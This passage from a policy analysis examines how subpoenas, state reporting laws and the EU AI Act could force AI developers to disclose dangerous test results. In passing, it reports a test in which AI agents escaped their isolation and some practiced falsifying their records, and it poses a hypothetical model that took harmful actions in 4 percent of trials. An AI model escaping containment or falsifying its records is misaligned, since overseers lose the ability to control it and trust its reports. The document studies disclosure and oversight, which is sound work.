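The New York City Council went further than Congress, though it sought testimony rather than test results. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) describes how Speaker Julie Menin invited five developers to a hearing on October 5. Meta accepted. Google and Anthropic declined by the September 25 deadline, and Menin authorized subpoenas for every company except Meta, to go out the following Monday. OpenAI and Google agreed on Sunday to attend, and Anthropic agreed late that night.

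SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not answered, so Menin subpoenaed it. Chen reported that the company then responded but would probably send nobody. The Council could have asked a state court to enforce the subpoena, but it does not appear to have done so.

The four companies that testified under oath sent policy staff and, in Anthropic's case, the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The headline of Clark (2026), *'I don't know'*, comes from the companies' answers about the risk of catastrophe. A witness can truthfully say "I don't know" about a forecast, but saying it about a particular test report that lists the witness as a reader would be much riskier. The Council had no such report to ask about.

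### State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Regulators have already demanded safety documents. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for a wide range of documents on how ChatGPT protects its users, according to *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push* (Mealha, 2026). *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (eWeek, 2026) adds that the subpoena covered ChatGPT's memory of past chats and its tendency to agree with users. A company preparing to sell shares must tell investors about an investigation of this size, but investors do not learn what the documents contain.

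On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, Axios reported. The FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations. It could look for deceptive safety claims by comparing the companies' marketing with their incident records.

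These subpoenas could reach records of the invented developer's 40 harmful trials if the company had told customers that its model was safe. The public would not see those records straight away, because federal law exempts papers that companies give the FTC in an investigation from public records requests. They normally become public only if the agency sues. The same law does not let the FTC withhold them from Congress, so a committee could also ask the agency for them.

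### What a subpoena would take in 2027

Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone. Senate committees more often require a vote or the agreement of the senior member from the other party. The minority party cannot issue a subpoena by itself in either chamber.

Democrats take control of both chambers, and of these powers, on January 3, 2027. Their AI bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, but a subpoena needs neither. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In an October letter, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI took actions its designers did not intend, a description that fits the invented finding almost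 exactly. Lofgren hopes to chair the House Science Committee, and as chair she could subpoena the same information.

It is uncertain whether anyone will do this. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about what they plan to investigate, and its entries from late November mostly concern the chipmaker Nvidia and export controls. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) reports on a plan for a special Senate committee on AI, which could compel documents only if the Senate gave it that power.

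Enforcement would also be harder than the tobacco case suggests. If a developer refused to comply, the full House or Senate would have to vote for contempt, and Trump's Justice Department could then decline to prosecute. A civil suit could outlast the two-year Congress that started it.

The volume of records is another obstacle. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for incidents in 2026, and a committee's staff could read only a tiny fraction of that many. The committee would do better to request written summaries of test results, lists of completed tests, and the private versions of published risk reports. It could also subpoena an outside evaluator such as METR, whose private report on the Hugging Face attack quotes the agents' reasoning far more fully than the public one. Such a subpoena might work once, but developers would probably show evaluators less afterwards.

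### Duties to report

An official has to decide to issue a subpoena, but new laws require AI developers to report some things without being asked. Cigarette makers largely escaped such a duty. From the mid-1980s they had to give the federal government a list of the ingredients they added to cigarettes, but they did not have to report their research on cancer or addiction, and the government had to keep the list secret.

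California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary with the companies' identities removed.

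The invented finding would probably not count as an incident. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception outside a test designed to provoke it. The invented model may not have deceived anyone. The Hugging Face attack would be a closer case. During a test meant to measure hacking rather than deception, the agents escaped their isolation and some practiced falsifying their records. OpenAI could still dispute whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

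The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic overlooked one of its break-ins from January until August 2026, and a company that searched its logs less carefully might never have to report a similar one.

SB 53's other reporting duties are more useful for disclosing a bad test result. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The 4 percent result would belong in one of these documents if the trials were part of such an assessment. A company that wanted to hide the result could call the trials routine quality testing, although a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk would still be illegal.

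Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Their definitions are close to California's, so the invented finding would probably fall outside them too.

Illinois also requires yearly audits from 2028. A large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and provide all the materials the audit reasonably requires. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement. Once the auditor delivers its findings, the company has 30 days to make a redacted version public, along with a summary.

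The audit checks whether the developer followed its published safety framework and made the required disclosures, not whether its models are safe. An auditor might notice that the company had left the 40 trials out of a release report, but would have no duty to judge whether a 4 percent rate was dangerous. The company must keep the unredacted audit while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so a later investigator would know that it existed and whom to ask for it.

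On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised external auditors and an independent committee to review their findings, Lau and colleagues report. In October a federal task force announced that developers must report incidents immediately, according to Axios. It is unclear what penalty a company would face for ignoring the order, or whether the public would see the reports.

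### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

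Most of the leading developers, though not Meta, have also signed the safety chapter of a code of practice, which is one way to show that they comply with the Act. Before selling one of the most capable models in Europe, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, the tests it ran and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code covers loss of control and cyberattacks, so a finding that a model took harmful actions in 4 percent of trials would almost certainly belong in that report. Signatories must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but trials that hurt nobody would probably not count as serious incidents.

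The public sees much less than the Commission does. A developer must publish only a summary of its model report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The developer may redact parts of the summary.

Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. It had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover this testing, because it exempts models used only for research before they go on sale. The Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, according to The Next Web, and the case for exemption is stronger for the prototype. If the lawyers are right, a developer could keep a dangerous result from the Commission as long as it kept the model off the market.

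The table applies these duties to the invented developer, assuming that it is large and has signed the European code.

| Duty | Who receives the report | What the public sees | Would the 4 percent result count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report, 15 days or 24 hours | California officials | A yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | Probably not |
| SB 53 report at a model's release | The public | A summary of risk assessments and results | Yes, if the trials were part of a catastrophic risk assessment |
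| New York and Illinois incident reports, 72 hours or 24 hours, from 2027 | State officials | Probably no individual reports | Probably not |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The company, then state officials and the public | A summary and a redacted copy | Only if leaving it out broke the disclosure rules |
| EU incident report, two to 15 days | The AI Office | Usually nothing | Probably not |
| EU report before a model's release | The AI Office | At most a redacted summary | Almost certainly |

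A false filing would expose the developer to a risk that the cigarette makers mostly avoided. If the developer left the trials out of its report to the AI Office and an employee later revealed them, investigators could compare the logs with the report. They would need to prove only that the company had the result and left it out, not what any executive believed about the danger.
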